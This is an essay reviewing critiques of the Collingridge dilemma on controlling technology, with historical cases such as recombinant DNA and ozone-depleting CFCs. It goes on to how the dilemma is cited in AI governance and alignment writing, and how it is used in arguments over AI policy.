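Judging from the system alone can also mislead a planner about how flexible it is. If all ten small units burn gas, the company is well protected against low demand but poorly protected against a rise in the price of gas. A single large plant that could burn either gas or oil would protect it better against that rise. A planner can therefore say how flexible a system is only with some idea of which changes to expect. Variety helps to some extent, since a mixture of gas units, wind turbines and home insulation protects against more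 kinds of surprise. Collingridge took up this theme in a chapter on resilience, flexibility and diversity for *Accident and design*, a collection of debates about risk management. Marchant and Stevens later made a related case in law in *Resilience*, which recommends resilience as a way to govern emerging technologies, largely because the risks are so hard to predict.

Collingridge has a better defence elsewhere in his work. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought people could avoid big mistakes by studying a class of similar decisions, even if they knew little about the technology itself. A company that cannot predict demand in ten years' time can still look up how earlier ten-year forecasts turned out. If demand fell far short of the forecast in six out of ten cases, the company would have a reason to put *p* above 40 per cent. This is still a rough prediction, so using the defence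 means accepting Croy's point that early prediction is partly reliable. The defence also needs a fair sample of past decisions, and Collingridge mostly studied ones that had gone wrong.

### Keeping some corrigible options

Croy proposed that people should always include some corrigible options among the alternatives they develop, instead of requiring every technology to be corrigible. When they know very little, they should pursue a varied set of options, and as their predictions improve they can concentrate on the most promising ones. This requires less foresight than Collingridge's rule, because nobody has to show that the corrigible option is the best. The electricity company could build large plants for the demand it is confident about and keep ordering a few small units. The manufacturers of small units would then stay in business, and the company's engineers would know how to run such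 units if its forecasts turned out to be wrong.

Croy applied the proposal to computers in education. Some developers in the 1980s and 1990s were building expert systems, which make decisions that teachers would otherwise make, and one had replaced graduate assistants in evaluating students' work. Others were building decision support systems, which give teachers information and leave the decisions to them. Croy considered the support systems more corrigible, because human teachers can adapt quickly to unplanned situations. He asked developers to pursue support systems "with as much vigor" as expert systems, without asking anyone to stop work on the latter. He also wanted funding for projects that moved slowly enough for people to notice mistakes and react.

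In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt warn that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might lead people to stop developing new technologies altogether. Croy's proposal also avoids this problem, because it allows inflexible technologies as long as others remain available. But it does not specify how many corrigible options to keep or how much to spend on them, so people still need some of the forecasts that Collingridge hoped to do without. It is also hard to apply to indivisible choices, such as where to dig a city's only railway tunnel. Competition can make corrigible options hard to keep, since a company that pays to maintain a second-best technology may lose customers to a rival that does not.

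## Does the history of technology bear the dilemma out?

Governments have several more decades of experience controlling technology than they did when Collingridge wrote his book. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, uses this longer record to test the dilemma. For each risk, he asks how much people understood early on and how much power they had to act. Understanding a risk means knowing which activities cause it, and how. Power includes technical skill, competent administrators, legal authority and political support.

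In Collingridge's account, knowledge of a technology grows as it ages, while control over it weakens. Parson examines the two separately and finds that both vary a great deal from case to case, often for reasons that have little to do with age. He describes three kinds of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have found much harder to manage.

| Kind of risk | Knowledge early on | Power to control | Examples |
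|---|---|---|---|
| *Better managed* | | | |
| New technology, familiar harm | Good | Contested at first, then stronger | Exhaust from new engines |
| Complex system with built-in precaution | Weak | Strong | Aviation, nuclear power |
| Risk arising within research | Very weak | Very strong | Recombinant DNA |
| *Harder to manage* | | | |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Missing until late | Weak at first | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
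| Harm that depends on people's reactions | Weak | Weak | Smartphones |
| Loosely defined technology | Weak | Weak, because rules miss their target | Nanotechnology, cloning |

### The better-managed risks

A new technology can pose a familiar danger, as a new engine does when it emits exhaust fumes. Parson thinks most of the major successes in environmental and safety regulation over the previous forty years involved technologies of this kind. People who wanted controls usually lost the first argument or two, but the technology's growth then helped their case. As the number of cars increased, it became harder to claim that exhaust fumes were too minor to matter, and engineers meanwhile showed that cleaner engines were affordable.

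Growth also entrenches a technology, so it probably makes the technology harder to change while increasing the number of people who want to change it.

Nuclear power stations and airliners are different. Nobody can reliably calculate the chance of a catastrophic accident, because the systems are complicated and the worst accidents are so rare that most operators will never see one. Parson argues that strong control has made up for this. Engineers include several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to a disaster. The organisations that operate the equipment are competent, and there are few enough of them to learn from one another's faults. People dread the worst outcomes so much that hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle.

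Parson puts expected public deaths from radiation at about zero for both Three Mile Island (1979) and Fukushima (2011). For Chernobyl (1986), he cites about 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. His main point about radiation holds, but his figure of roughly fifty deaths from the Fukushima evacuation now looks much too low. Japanese authorities have since attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the hardship that followed the disaster.

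This seems awkward for Collingridge, since Parson reports that he saw nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma. But Parson is mostly interested in deaths, whereas Collingridge objected to the cost of correcting a mistaken programme. A reactor can be very safe and still be a bad investment. Having a few large stations run by specialists makes safety rules easier to enforce, but it also makes the stations harder to give up.

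### Recombinant DNA

In 1972, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University made recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They joined DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. They had planned to put DNA like this into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

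Nobody knew whether the danger was real. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to voluntarily put off the riskier experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. For some experiments, researchers would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

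Scientists then tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than as an ordinary virus. From the end of the 1970s, the NIH relaxed its rules in stages. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. The disasters that the scientists had feared have not happened.

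By Collingridge's standard, these scientists knew too little to justify controlling the technology, but they controlled it anyway. They could do this because few laboratories did such work and most of them depended on public money. Parson adds that private researchers tend to follow the rules of public funders, and that scientists in a small field know one another well enough to debate a risk calmly. An unnecessary precaution would also have done little harm, because it would mainly have delayed research. The rules were therefore corrigible in Collingridge's sense. If they were too strict, scientists could discover this by experiment and the NIH could loosen them. Lax rules might have let a dangerous organism escape, which no later rule change could have corrected.

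Parson discusses two other research cases. In the first, some physicists wondered whether new particle accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts assessed the risk while the machines were still being built, so no moratorium was needed. The second case concerns experiments intended to make dangerous flu viruses spread between mammals. The US government paused funding for these in 2014, allowed it again in 2017 and restricted it in 2025. Scientists still disagree about whether covid-19 began with a laboratory accident, but if it did, research has also produced one of the worst failures of control in history.

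### The harder risks

Some harms depend mostly on how people react to a technology. Nobody could have worked out from the design of a smartphone how it would affect road safety or teenagers' social lives. Even better fuel economy leads people to drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. Parson thinks cases like these fit Collingridge's original argument best, since the reactions take years to appear. Such harms are also difficult to control. If a device is useful or harmful depending on who has it, rules about the device may target the wrong thing, while rules about behaviour are hard to enforce and may restrict people's liberty. Parson points to the history of attempts to limit the harm from guns.

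Other technologies are hard to govern because people use one name for many different things. "Nanotechnology" covers ingredients in sunscreen and parts of computer chips, whose hazards have little in common. A law on the whole category will restrict harmless products, but researchers can easily avoid a narrow one, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning. Parson also includes artificial intelligence in this group.

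But the most bitter environmental disputes usually began when scientists discovered that something apparently harmless caused damage in a previously unknown way. Parson's examples include smog from car exhaust, DDT and similar chemicals that build up in animals' fat, and acid rain. He leaves out climate change because scientists have known its basic mechanism for more than a century. He thinks a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does.

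### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had put lead in petrol, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, and manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how CFCs might damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The stability that made CFCs safe to use in kitchens also lets them drift up into the stratosphere, because almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. There, strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of the reaction unchanged.

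Manufacturers replied that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third. More than twenty countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996. A United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

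Much of the CFC history fits the dilemma. For 46 years nobody knew about the harm, and by then a large industry depended on CFCs. Rich countries took another 22 years to stop making them, and the ozone layer will take decades more to recover. Parson also discusses a 1993 paper on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, which suggests why ignorance can delay control. They argued that when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can survive, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate. Much the same happened with CFCs, until the Antarctic measurements made optimism harder to defend.

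But governments did change an entrenched technology, and it cost less than industry had predicted. They could start with spray cans, which had cheap substitutes, and leave refrigerators for later. The treaty also required them to review its limits regularly in light of new science. Collingridge would have approved, since this made the original decision easier to correct.

The case also shows a problem with using Parson's categories to judge new technologies. A careful regulator in 1930 would have tested CFCs for toxicity and flammability, the usual dangers of refrigerants, and concluded that they were safe. The regulator would have classed them as a new technology with familiar harms, and nobody would have noticed the mistake until 1974. So the categories explain past cases well, but anyone who applies them to a new technology still faces the dilemma's prediction horn.

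### Good management or good luck?

For each of his better-managed groups, Parson cautions that a clean record may reflect luck. Laws that lag behind pollution succeed only if nature can tolerate the damage in the meantime. Low death tolls over a few decades are also weak evidence about accidents that might happen once in several centuries. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through forty years without one is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. Parson has more confidence in the records of nuclear power and aviation because both industries have had many smaller failures to learn from.

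He is least confident about research. He suggests that the experts who assessed its risks had so little evidence that their work may have been a kind of ritual, and that humanity may have taken a risk and been lucky. This now seems too pessimistic about recombinant DNA, because scientists have done enormous numbers of these experiments without disaster. But it may fairly describe the decision in 1975, when nobody had that track record.

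Parson concludes that the record refutes only the most extreme form of the dilemma, and one good counterexample is enough for that. Croy's reconstruction of the stage version of the argument includes the premises that early control is impossible and that late control is not feasible. Recombinant DNA contradicts the first, and CFCs contradict the second. Neither case contradicts Collingridge's own, milder claim. Testing that claim properly would require counting successes and failures in a fair sample of technologies. Parson gives illustrations instead, and he says his groups are neither complete nor sharply separate.

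Parson expects the harder risks to become more common, partly because new technologies are becoming more versatile. He mentions gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. Once such kits are in thousands of homes, there is little anyone can do about them. He therefore suggests that governments may have to control some technologies before their risks are clear, then adjust the rules as they learn more. This is close to Collingridge's advice, applied to regulations instead of machines, and the NIH guidelines are an encouraging precedent. Parson admits that this approach would give experts more power at the expense of elected legislators.

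### Is technology separate from society?

Other critics think Collingridge described the problem wrongly. One was Ron Johnston, in a 1984 article in *Social Studies of Science*. According to Genus and Stirling, he was among those who considered Collingridge an "externalist", meaning that he separated technology too sharply from society. On this view, Collingridge imagined a technology that develops by itself while society tries to control it from outside.

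In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) use the history of the bicycle to show that society shaped the machine from the beginning. Athletic young men liked the high front wheel because it was fast and daring, but women and older riders thought it was dangerous. Designers responded to these and other groups, and the result was the lower modern bicycle.

Collingridge replied in 1985 that technology obviously has a social and institutional side, which is a reasonable defence of most of his work. But his image of a controller steering a system places the controller outside that system.

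Johnston's charge qualifies the dilemma but doesn't weaken it much. If different groups shape a technology from the start, it makes sense to ask which of them have a say, as well as whether "society" can control it. But designs still settle, as the modern bicycle had by about 1900, when factories, repair shops and riders' habits had adapted to it. Pinch and Bijker call this settling "closure", and it closely resembles entrenchment.

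Genus and Stirling describe a related criticism by Kiran, who studied telecare (technology for looking after people in their own homes) in the Netherlands in 2012. He thinks a choice between acting early and acting late is too crude. It may be better for people from several disciplines to work out together what a technology is for while it is still developing. This adds a useful middle stage, though the participants would still have to guess at many of the effects.

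### Time, knowledge and power

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions behind the dilemma. The first, about time, is that innovation proceeds in a line from science to the market and is much easier to control at the scientific end. The second, about knowledge, is that people need facts about consequences, preferably in numbers. The third, about power, is that outsiders such as politicians do the controlling. They compare this to an engineer who observes a machine tool from the outside, predicts what it will do and adjusts it.

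They doubt all three, partly because of what they call "technoscience", research with practical aims from the start. They think the boundary between pure science and its applications has blurred since Collingridge did his case studies.

The objection about time is the most damaging, because the stage version of the dilemma requires a technology to be either early or late. In 1978 CFCs were both, since they were easy to remove from spray cans but hard to remove from refrigerators. This supports Croy's objection that prediction comes by degrees, and suggests that control does too. The strategy version holds up better, since anyone dealing with CFCs in refrigerators still had to choose between predicting harm and reacting to it.

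The objection about power only qualifies the dilemma. The scientists who wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments stopped the work themselves, so control need not come from outside. But this worked in a small field where the researchers could agree among themselves, and most technologies eventually spread far beyond such a group.

Liebert and Schmidt's challenge to the assumption about knowledge is more hopeful. If research has a purpose from the beginning, people can debate that purpose while funders are still setting priorities, before any consequences appear. This would work well for some research, such as a proposal to make a deadly flu virus more contagious, because anyone who reads it can see what might go wrong. But it would not have helped with CFCs, because Midgley's purpose was to make a refrigerator that did not poison people, and hardly anyone would have objected to that.

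They do not claim that their approach eliminates the dilemma. DRZE's *Collingridge dilemma*, a short reading list from a German bioethics centre, describes their paper as a defence of Collingridge's approach. This seems right, because they criticise his assumptions but keep his problem and much of his advice.

### When values change too

All of this assumes that people will recognise a harm when it occurs. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, argue that a technology can also change the values people use to judge it. So early on, we don't know which effects a technology will have or how we will judge them.

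The car is an example. In 1908, most people in American cities thought pedestrians had every right to walk in the road. By the 1930s, many blamed pedestrians for getting in the way of cars, and cities were fining them for jaywalking. Someone in 1908 who correctly predicted that cars would force pedestrians off the streets would have thought it a serious harm, but many of their grandchildren would hardly have noticed it.

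Kudina and Verbeek reject two existing ways of dealing with this. Some ethicists write "technomoral scenarios", stories about how technology and morality might change together, which Kudina and Verbeek consider too speculative to be reliable. Others treat the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society and regulate it as they learn, which means giving up on anticipating its effects. Kudina and Verbeek suggest watching how people's values start to change when they first encounter a technology, and using this to make modest predictions.

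One study looked at Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small screen that Google began selling to early users in 2013. The researchers used online discussions to examine how people gave privacy new meanings in response to the device. For example, someone who has never minded being seen in a café may object to being filmed there, and will have to explain the difference.

Their argument makes the dilemma worse, because it adds another thing nobody can know in advance. It also creates a problem for Collingridge's remedy, because people will not correct something they no longer regard as a mistake. He did say people should keep their values open to criticism, but this is hard when a value has changed so gradually that nobody remembers the old one.

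The evidence from Google Glass is limited, however, because Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015, before it had become common. The discussions can show how people started to rethink privacy, but not what they would have thought after twenty years of living among people who wore cameras on their faces.

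## How did the idea reach writing about AI, and how widely is it used there?

Kudina and Verbeek belong to a European tradition of research on technology that has discussed Collingridge since the 1980s. Most people who write about AI learned of his dilemma much later, through research policy or law.

### Technology assessment

The United States Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995. European parliaments created similar bodies from the mid-1980s, including the Danish Board of Technology and a Dutch office that later became the Rathenau Institute. Their staff faced the dilemma in practice, because politicians tend to ask about a technology once it is in the news, when companies may already have invested heavily in it.

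Dutch researchers responded with "constructive technology assessment", in which assessors take part while engineers are still designing. For a new hospital monitor, they might bring nurses and patients together with the manufacturer before it settled on a design. Arie Rip and Johan Schot, who helped develop the approach, hoped that early and repeated contact would give designers some idea of a technology's effects while they could still act on it.

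### Croy's computer tutors

Croy had already applied nearly all of Collingridge's theory to one form of AI, the computer tutor, in 1996. Many researchers wanted to build such tutors. In 1979 the philosopher Patrick Suppes had predicted that, by about 2020, a computer would be able to hold the kind of intimate dialogue with a student that Socrates recommended. Benjamin Bloom's work in the 1980s seemed to show how valuable individual tutoring could be. Students with their own human tutor scored two standard deviations higher than students in classes of thirty, so the average tutored student did better than about 98 per cent of the class. Later studies found much smaller gains. Expert systems then gave programmers a way to try building computer tutors, and one researcher studied how people teach the programming language LISP one-to-one.

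Croy's preference for programs that support teachers rather than replace them depended on computers still falling short of people in judgement and the ability to learn. A teacher can learn from a single case. An automated tutor can repeat a lesson endlessly to almost any number of pupils, which is useful but would also spread a mistake to all of them.

He also had some evidence from television, radio and programmed textbooks, which schools had already tried. These had often disappointed people and sometimes threatened educational values such as cooperation, so he knew roughly which harms to monitor, even though he could not predict what computer tutors would do. He favoured slow development partly because it would let schools see how dependent they were becoming on particular hardware and software. The article appeared in a philosophy of technology journal and does not seem to have started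 a tradition among AI researchers.

### Responsible innovation

The dilemma reached a larger audience through responsible innovation, an approach that Richard Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe described in 2012. In 2013 they published a framework for it. Under the framework, researchers should anticipate what a technology might do, reflect on their own assumptions, include the people it may affect, and respond by changing course. This addresses both horns of the dilemma, because researchers imagine several possible futures instead of forecasting one, and do so before they have built much.

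One early trial of responsible innovation was a British project on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The engineers planned to test a balloon and a one-kilometre hose using only water. The test was harmless in itself, but the research councils first made the team answer questions about public opinion and the technology's possible uses. The team cancelled the test in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. The European Union later included responsible innovation in Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, so many computer scientists encountered it when they applied for funding.

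Bernd Stahl, who worked on computer ethics at De Montfort University, did a lot to bring these ideas to AI. From 2009 to 2011 he coordinated ETICA, a European project that tried to identify the ethical problems of about a dozen emerging technologies, including AI, robotics and quantum computing. In 2014 he and three colleagues proposed that computer ethics should develop into responsible innovation. His book *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future* (2021) describes AI as an ecosystem of companies, researchers, regulators and users who influence one another. Stahl treats the dilemma as a lasting difficulty for anyone doing ethics while a technology is still taking shape.

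*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which measures how well prepared countries are for the possibility that AI systems could be sentient, combines the Collingridge dilemma with the responsible innovation framework. It assesses whether societies are anticipating the problem, reflecting on their current rules, including the relevant people and keeping their institutions flexible.

Responsible innovation also reached the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where much of the early research on extreme risks from AI took place. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg discusses speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, drawing on a paper that presents this strategy from a responsible innovation perspective. His oldest example is the Mohists of ancient China, who taught cities to defend themselves so that wars of conquest would become impractical. The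 strategy still faces Collingridge's problem, because people have to recognise early which technologies will protect them.

### Morozov's essay

The critic Evgeny Morozov explained the dilemma to general readers in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, a short essay for the website Edge. He called the dilemma one of the most elegant ways to explain many modern ethical quandaries, which suggests that he was answering Edge's 2012 question, which asked contributors for their favourite deep, elegant or beautiful explanation. He described Collingridge as "an obscure academic". His two examples were drones and automated facial recognition, so the essay already touched on AI.

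Morozov quoted the maxim from Collingridge's preface that change is easy before anyone can foresee the need for it. Papers on AI now repeat it, including *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. Morozov may have helped spread the maxim, but people who quote it usually cite Collingridge's book, so it is hard to know how many found it through Morozov.

### Lawyers and the pacing problem

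Lawyers came to the subject through the law's recurring struggle to keep up with technology. Lyria Bennett Moses wrote about this in 2007, and Gary Marchant and colleagues published a book on this "pacing problem" in 2011. In a *UCLA Law Review* article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson then called Collingridge's dilemma the best-known statement of the tension between knowledge and control. Parson later helped run a programme on AI at UCLA's law school.

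Writers on AI often mention the dilemma and the pacing problem together, but they disagree about how the two are related. Srinivas (2023) presented them as separate reasons in *Two reasons AI is hard to regulate*, an article in the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) also separates them, and adds that slow legal institutions make the dilemma worse. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, list the dilemma as one of four causes of the pacing problem. *The Moral Check* (2026) credits Collingridge with both the dilemma and the pacing problem. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer had already described the dilemma as "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", with more stress on its social causes.

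Srinivas's version is the most accurate because the two problems have different causes. Clarke and Whittlestone are also partly right, since lawmakers who cannot anticipate a technology's effects will often act late.

### Who cites the dilemma in AI governance?

Clarke and Whittlestone, both then at Cambridge, surveyed ways in which AI might change the world for a century or more. They found five areas: science, cooperation, power, values, and how people form beliefs and solve problems. They discuss the dilemma under science, where they worry that AI could speed up research so much that governments fall further behind. Their examples include engineered pathogens and machines that would build objects atom by atom. They also attribute this lag, known as the pacing problem, to companies knowing more than governments about new technologies, being able to pay much higher salaries, and lobbying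 to keep rules that benefit them. They therefore apply the dilemma more to what AI may help people invent than to AI itself.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, applies the dilemma directly to AI. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of his book on global AI governance, one part of his framework draws on Collingridge to help decide when to act. But the dilemma is only one of many tools he uses. His earlier literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, organizes the field by the technical, deployment and governance conditions that affect AI. It includes lessons from theory and from past attempts to govern technology, but its summary doesn't list the dilemma as a separate category.

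Most of the other writers who cite the dilemma are academics proposing or assessing ways to govern AI. They usually mention it near the beginning, to explain why their subject is difficult. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a law paper on insuring the companies that build the most advanced AI, calls managing such a fast-moving technology "a classic case" of the dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* uses the dilemma and the pacing problem to explain why AI policy proposals are so numerous and so hard to judge.

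The dilemma also appears in teaching material. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of the AI safety textbook *AI Safety Atlas*, explains it in a short optional note without mentioning the book that introduced the dilemma. The note may have more influence than a citation in a specialised paper, because its readers are still learning which ideas matter in the field.

Governments have encountered a similar idea called the "evidence dilemma", introduced by the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila provided the report's secretariat. The dilemma is that policymakers have to choose between acting on AI risks with little evidence and waiting until it may be too late. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting too long.

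Nobody appears to have published a count of how often writers on AI cite Collingridge, and any count would depend on the search used. A search for his book would miss Grey and Segerie, who do not cite it, and a search for his name would miss official reports that use the phrase "evidence dilemma". Frances Pinter in London and St. Martin's Press in New York both published the book, so a database might list the two editions separately. It is fair to call the dilemma a familiar reference in writing on AI governance, but there is no count to show what share of that writing uses it or whether the share is growing.

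### Technical alignment and the forums

The dilemma seems to come up much less often in technical work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists Collingridge's book in its references, but it is about using law to guide AI systems, so it is close to the governance literature.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, does begin a mathematical argument with the dilemma. Yao starts from a rule that safety engineers use to describe how much risk people accept:

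*F* × *N*^α ≤ *k*

Here *F* is how often an accident happens, *N* is how many people it kills, *k* is a constant, and α is at least 1, so society accepts large accidents only if they are very rare. If α is 1 and *k* is 0.01, society would accept an accident that kills ten people once in a thousand years, but one that kills ten million only once in a billion years.

Yao replaces the number of deaths with the damage an AI system could do, which grows as the system becomes more capable. The acceptable probability of a catastrophe therefore falls towards zero, as does the acceptable "alignment error", which is roughly the share of situations in which the system behaves unsafely. Yao argues that the computing needed to check for such small errors grows exponentially with capability, so the most dangerous systems would be the hardest to verify.

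The first step works only if damage can grow without limit, but the worst an AI system could do to people is kill all of them. With 8 billion people and the same numbers, the acceptable frequency would be about once in 800 billion years, which is still above zero. The difference matters little in practice, because nobody could verify that figure either.

A bigger problem is that Yao's argument isn't really a version of Collingridge's, although the dilemma motivates it and Yao presents it as a formalisation. Yao's model leaves out entrenchment, and its system becomes harder to understand as it advances, whereas Collingridge expected knowledge to improve with time.

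Much informal discussion of AI safety takes place on the web forums LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. A widely read post about the dilemma is hard to find on any of them. This is only weak evidence that the idea is little used there, since passing mentions in long comment threads are easy to miss. The forums' audience also overlaps with that of AI governance research, because some governance researchers, including Maas, post on the EA Forum.

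People on the forums make similar arguments without naming Collingridge. For example, klevanoff, commenting on an EA Forum post about AI strategy, warned that badly conceived early actions can make later correction harder. The commenter added that people would ideally wait until they were nearly certain, but that this is impractical. Both points resemble Collingridge's, especially the idea that an early decision can itself become entrenched.

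Alignment researchers may not need the dilemma because they already have a starker argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, has argued that people must align a sufficiently powerful AI system correctly on the first critical attempt, because nobody could try again after a failure. Someone who accepts this has little reason to use a theory in which late correction is difficult but usually possible.

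### Is this a rare success?

Other ideas from the study of technology have spread among writers on AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents. He began with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, where several small faults combined in a way that confused the operators. In such systems the parts interact in ways nobody expects, and they are so tightly coupled that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

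Writers on AI took up Perrow's theory early and in some depth. Paul Scharre applied it in 2016 to autonomous weapons, which might make a series of mistakes faster than a soldier could stop them. Maas published a paper in 2018 on regulating for "normal AI accidents", and Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside discussed the theory in their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks. These writers use Perrow's account of what causes accidents to think about how AI systems might fail, whereas most writers on AI who mention Collingridge use only his statement of the problem.

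In 1980, the year Collingridge's book came out, Langdon Winner argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" that the design of an object can settle a political question. In his most famous example, low parkway bridges on Long Island kept out buses, and therefore many poor and Black visitors who wanted to reach the beach. Later scholars have disputed the example, but researchers who study bias in machine learning still often cite Winner, because a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with darker skin can put some people at a disadvantage without anyone passing a law against them.

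Collingridge's success does not look rare. Perrow has probably influenced research into AI accidents at least as much, and Winner's ideas are more common in AI ethics. But Collingridge's dilemma does seem to appear in an unusually wide range of places, from insurance law to the possible sentience of machines. This may be because it takes one sentence to explain and applies to almost any new technology, while Perrow's theory requires some knowledge of how a particular system works. Grey and Segerie put their note on the dilemma in a section about accidents, which describes the *Challenger* disaster and a spacecraft lost because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code. Perrow's theory would have suited those examples better, but the section also mentions CFCs, which fit the dilemma well.

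## What do people use the dilemma to argue about AI policy?

People who want opposite AI policies can both argue from the dilemma, because it applies to almost any new technology. It involves two harms, one from controlling a technology too early and one from controlling it too late, and Collingridge's statement of it doesn't specify which is greater.

The disagreement is over how likely an AI system is to be dangerous, how hard bad rules are to repeal and how much damage the rules would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has to decide now whether to regulate a new kind of AI system. Waiting does 100 units of harm if the system turns out to be dangerous, and regulating does 20 units of harm if it turns out to be safe. Regulating now does less expected harm if the chance of danger is above 20/(20 + 100), or about 17 per cent. But if bad rules are hard to repeal, an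 unnecessary one might do 300 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent. If the harm from an unnecessary rule stays at 20 but the rule would prevent only a quarter of the damage, the threshold is about 44 per cent.

People who want early rules have to assume that the rules will target the right problems or that mistakes in them will do little harm. People who want to wait assume that a bad law is harder to undo than a bad technology. A middle position is that governments should write rules early and keep changing them, which depends on governments continuing to update them.

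### Acting early

In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Josu Eguiluz and three colleagues use the dilemma against people who want less regulation. They argue that by the time everyone can see what AI does to society, AI may be too deeply embedded for the law to change. They want governments to act early but flexibly, and offer the European Union's AI Act as a model.

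Most of the historical evidence that Eguiluz and his colleagues give shows late regulation succeeding. In 1959, an airline passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The figure for the United States and the EU is now about 1 in 29 million, and they give much of the credit to stricter rules. But airlines had been carrying passengers for decades by 1959. The US Congress tightened its drug laws in 1962, after thalidomide had harmed more than 10,000 babies around the world. Both cases show how much harm waiting can cause, but also that governments can successfully regulate an established industry.

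Another of their examples is SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud. A court stopped it in 2020 because it violated human rights. (They link the ruling to the Dutch government's resignation, but the government resigned in 2021 over a separate scandal about childcare benefits.) The court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, so a very general law from 1950 was enough to correct a new technology.

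Arguments for early rules are more persuasive when they concern harm that AI is already doing, such as the faked recording of a candidate that spread during Slovakia's 2023 election. But if people can already see the harm, the case for rules hardly depends on the dilemma, because governments know what to prevent and only have to act before AI becomes harder to change.

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, makes a similar case without mentioning Collingridge. It draws on ten scenarios for the future of AI written by the Centre's researchers, and concludes that time is running out to set up basic rules and safety standards, partly because AI may speed up its own development. It cites estimates that developers use four to five times more computing power each year to train their models and that algorithms become about three times more efficient, and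 multiplies these to get a yearly "capability gain" of 12 to 15 times. That figure is overstated, because a model trained with twelve times as much effective computing power is not twelve times as capable. Still, the AI Act took more than three years to pass, and a law that takes that long will struggle to keep up with a technology that changes every few months.

The same researchers worry that the AI Act was premature and could commit institutions to an approach that does not suit how AI develops. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because they mostly want governments to hire technical experts, revise policies faster and get better at forecasting. Expertise is useful however AI turns out, so governments don't have to predict precisely what they will need it for. But they also suspect countries will cooperate only after a serious incident. If they are right, one kind of control will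 become easier with time, much as the growing number of cars made it easier to argue for limits on exhaust fumes.

Tony Rost applies the dilemma to the possibility of conscious AI in *The Sentience Readiness Index*. He argues that countries should now build the institutions they would need, while AI designs and laws are still easy to change, instead of waiting for proof of consciousness. He scored 31 jurisdictions on a 100-point scale in areas such as policy, research and public discussion. None did well, with the United Kingdom highest at 49. Rost used language models to help with the scoring and calls the findings exploratory.

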